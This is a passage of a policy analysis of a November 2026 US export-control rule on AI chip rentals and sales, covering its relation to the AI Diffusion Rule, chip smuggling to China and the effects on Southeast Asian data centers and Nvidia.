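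That last similarity could have large effects. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that the AI Diffusion Rule would damage the business case for many data center operators in middle-group countries, and named India, Brazil, the Middle East and Johor in Malaysia as places it might affect. SemiAnalysis expected many of the chips to go to large US cloud companies operating overseas instead. The exclusion for US-headquartered companies creates the same incentive in Malaysia and Brazil, though not in India.

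The differences matter more, however. The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to manage the spread, or "diffusion", of the largest clusters and most capable models around the world, even among trustworthy buyers. BIS has now given up most of that control and concentrated on China.

BIS also mainly restored its October 2023 system, which predates the AI Diffusion Rule, adding five countries and extending it to rented chips.

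The "AI Diffusion 2.0" label would have suited the worldwide licensing draft of March 2026 better. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) described that draft at the time as a "tiered review mechanism", and BIS left the tiers out of the November rule.

The label "AI Diffusion 2.0" is misleading as a description of the whole rule, but it is a fair complaint from a data center operator in Kuala Lumpur, who avoided one licensing system and now faces another.

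### Whether this is the promised replacement

In 2025 the administration promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule with "a much simpler rule that unleashes American innovation and ensures American AI dominance" (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*).

In a narrow sense, BIS has now replaced the AI Diffusion Rule. It deleted the worldwide license requirement and put new requirements in the same paragraph of the EAR. But BIS doesn't present the new rule as the promised replacement. It doesn't mention the AI Diffusion Rule in its press release, and it lists the rescission last in the summary, after the restriction on data centers, the five countries and the changes for chip factories.

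The rules' identification numbers support the same conclusion. The government assigns one to each planned regulation, and the Federal Register entry for the AI Diffusion Rule shows that its number, 0694-AJ90, was reused for a project called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". BIS issued the November 2026 rule under a different number, 0694-AK50. This is weak evidence, because an agency can merge one project into another.

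BIS had been working on a replacement for the Diffusion Rule for over a year, but it credited this rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. According to Stan, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This authorship also makes the rule look more like a response to the remote access problem, which dealt with some unfinished business as well, than the planned replacement.

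It also leaves out much of the streamlined framework BIS had planned for deploying American AI technology abroad. Such a framework would presumably tell a country such as Singapore what it has to do to get reliable access to chips. Singapore instead asked for "trusted access" after the rule came out.

In May 2025 the risk intelligence company Kharon judged from the three guidance documents published with the announcement that BIS appeared to be "taking narrower aim at China's access in particular". That assessment may have been a better guide to the administration's intentions than the official promise. The November 2026 rule continues in that direction.

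Whether the new rule is "much simpler" depends on the buyer. A Polish company without Chinese customers has almost nothing left to comply with, but a Japanese cloud company that serves Chinese customers has to trace their ownership, count TPP across linked sites and work out whether a customer that claims to be running a shopping app is actually training a chatbot.

BIS could still issue a separate framework for trusted buyers, but it doesn't say in the press release or the summary whether it plans to.

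### The effect on China's computing power

Chinese AI developers have a lot to lose. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Jing Yang, the Asia bureau chief of The Information, said in the interview *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026) that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than computing power to spend it on. If that is right, they can't easily replace a lost rental by paying more for another one.

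The rule will take away far less than half of China's computing power, though. Grunewald's figure combines rented chips with smuggled ones, and a license requirement for Malaysian data centers does not affect chips already smuggled into Shanghai. BIS may also approve some rentals, and customers can still rent below the threshold.

The smuggled share could be large. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would be about a million H100s, but this conversion is very rough because the total probably includes several kinds of chips.

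Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. The servers China reports importing from Taiwan are worth 75 times those Taiwan reports exporting to China. They acknowledge that some of this gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures, but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. The category also includes ordinary servers that need no license.

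They argue that AI servers can be identified by price. The Indonesian and Malaysian figures imply an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. At roughly $40,000 per chip, a server with eight H100s would cost about $320,000, so the range is plausible for AI hardware. This is good evidence that expensive AI servers have been reaching China through Southeast Asia, but weaker evidence for the 1.5 gigawatt total, which also depends on SemiAnalysis's private data.

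For these physical shipments, the license requirement for the five countries probably matters more than the restriction on renting. The AI Diffusion Rule might have helped too. Grunewald writes that Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. At $40,000 per chip, that is about 115,000 chips, more than twice what BIS would have allocated to Malaysia for three years. Some of the servers may have been bought before 2025 or gone to other countries. But if the AI Diffusion Rule had been enforced, a company buying on that scale would have needed licenses or validated status, and BIS could have asked who its customers were.

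The 2025 rule could therefore have limited Chinese rentals indirectly, by capping the number of chips available to rent. The November 2026 rule restricts the rentals themselves and does not cap the number of chips. It is better targeted, but it depends more on operators being honest about their customers.

SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may adapt by training models inside China and running them overseas, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Running models at scale abroad can also require a license, but companies can split that work among small data centers more easily than they can split training.

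Chinese companies can also use data centers in the United States. Carnegie wrote in May 2026 that they could legally rent chips there, and Nanos and colleagues say they can even build data centers there and use them from abroad. The November 2026 rule covers only overseas data centers, so it could push some Chinese AI training from Johor to Virginia.

China could also let its companies buy H200s directly, since BIS now considers those sales case by case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warned in February that reopening H200 sales while Congress moved to restrict cloud access sent "mixed signals" about US aims. The November 2026 rule has increased that tension, because a Chinese company might get permission to own H200s in Shanghai but be refused permission to rent the same chips in Osaka, where the operator could cut off its access.

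### Disagreement about whether the restriction is wise

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, Representative John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as "an important step" that would help protect America's lead in AI. He said China had been exploiting loopholes for years.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, objected to calling the Malaysian data centers a loophole. In his view, the US government had chosen most of the arrangement, for good reasons. One could argue, for example, that Chinese developers who rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia have less reason to support Huawei, and that the chips stay where the United States has some influence. He is right that the rentals were generally legal and that officials knew about them. But the government tolerated them partly because BIS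 and Congress could not agree on how to stop them, so "chosen" may be too strong.

SemiAnalysis takes a position between these two. A few days before the rule came out, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that they strongly believed in some restrictions but that "poorly shaped ones are damaging to US interests". They were discussing legislation such as the Remote Access Security Act, but their point also applies to this rule. Case-by-case review and the exemption for recommender systems make the rule better targeted than a ban, but it is still broader than it needs to be because it sets a low threshold and has no small-quantity exception for local buyers in the five countries.

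### The effect on US sales

The immediate disruption went further than the rule required. Within ten days, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. ChinaTechNews.com's *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on three people familiar with the matter, that Dell and Supermicro had told buyers in those countries that Nvidia would block their orders. BIS required licenses for most of these sales but had not banned them. Nvidia was under intense scrutiny over Megaspeed at the time and may have been acting out of caution.

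SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI, enough to rent about 240,000 H100s for three years at $2 per chip per hour. Much of that money would have gone to foreign data center operators, and some of the delayed business may return once BIS starts granting licenses, so the figure doesn't measure lost American sales.

US chipmakers can also sell to other buyers. If a Malaysian operator cancels an order for 10,000 chips, a US cloud company can buy them and install them in Johor without a license. Gayed, who writes for investors, called the exclusion a "five-country carve-out" for the largest US cloud companies and argued that Nvidia's shares stood out at 16.2 times earnings. Share prices also reflect many other things, but his argument fits SemiAnalysis's earlier prediction that restrictions on middle-group countries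 would change who bought the chips more than how many Nvidia sold.

The region could lose more. Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could "snuff out" Southeast Asia's data center boom. Banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects, and operators that signed Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, according to Nanos and colleagues. These operators may struggle to find buyers nearby, because selling the chips to another Malaysian company now also requires a US license.
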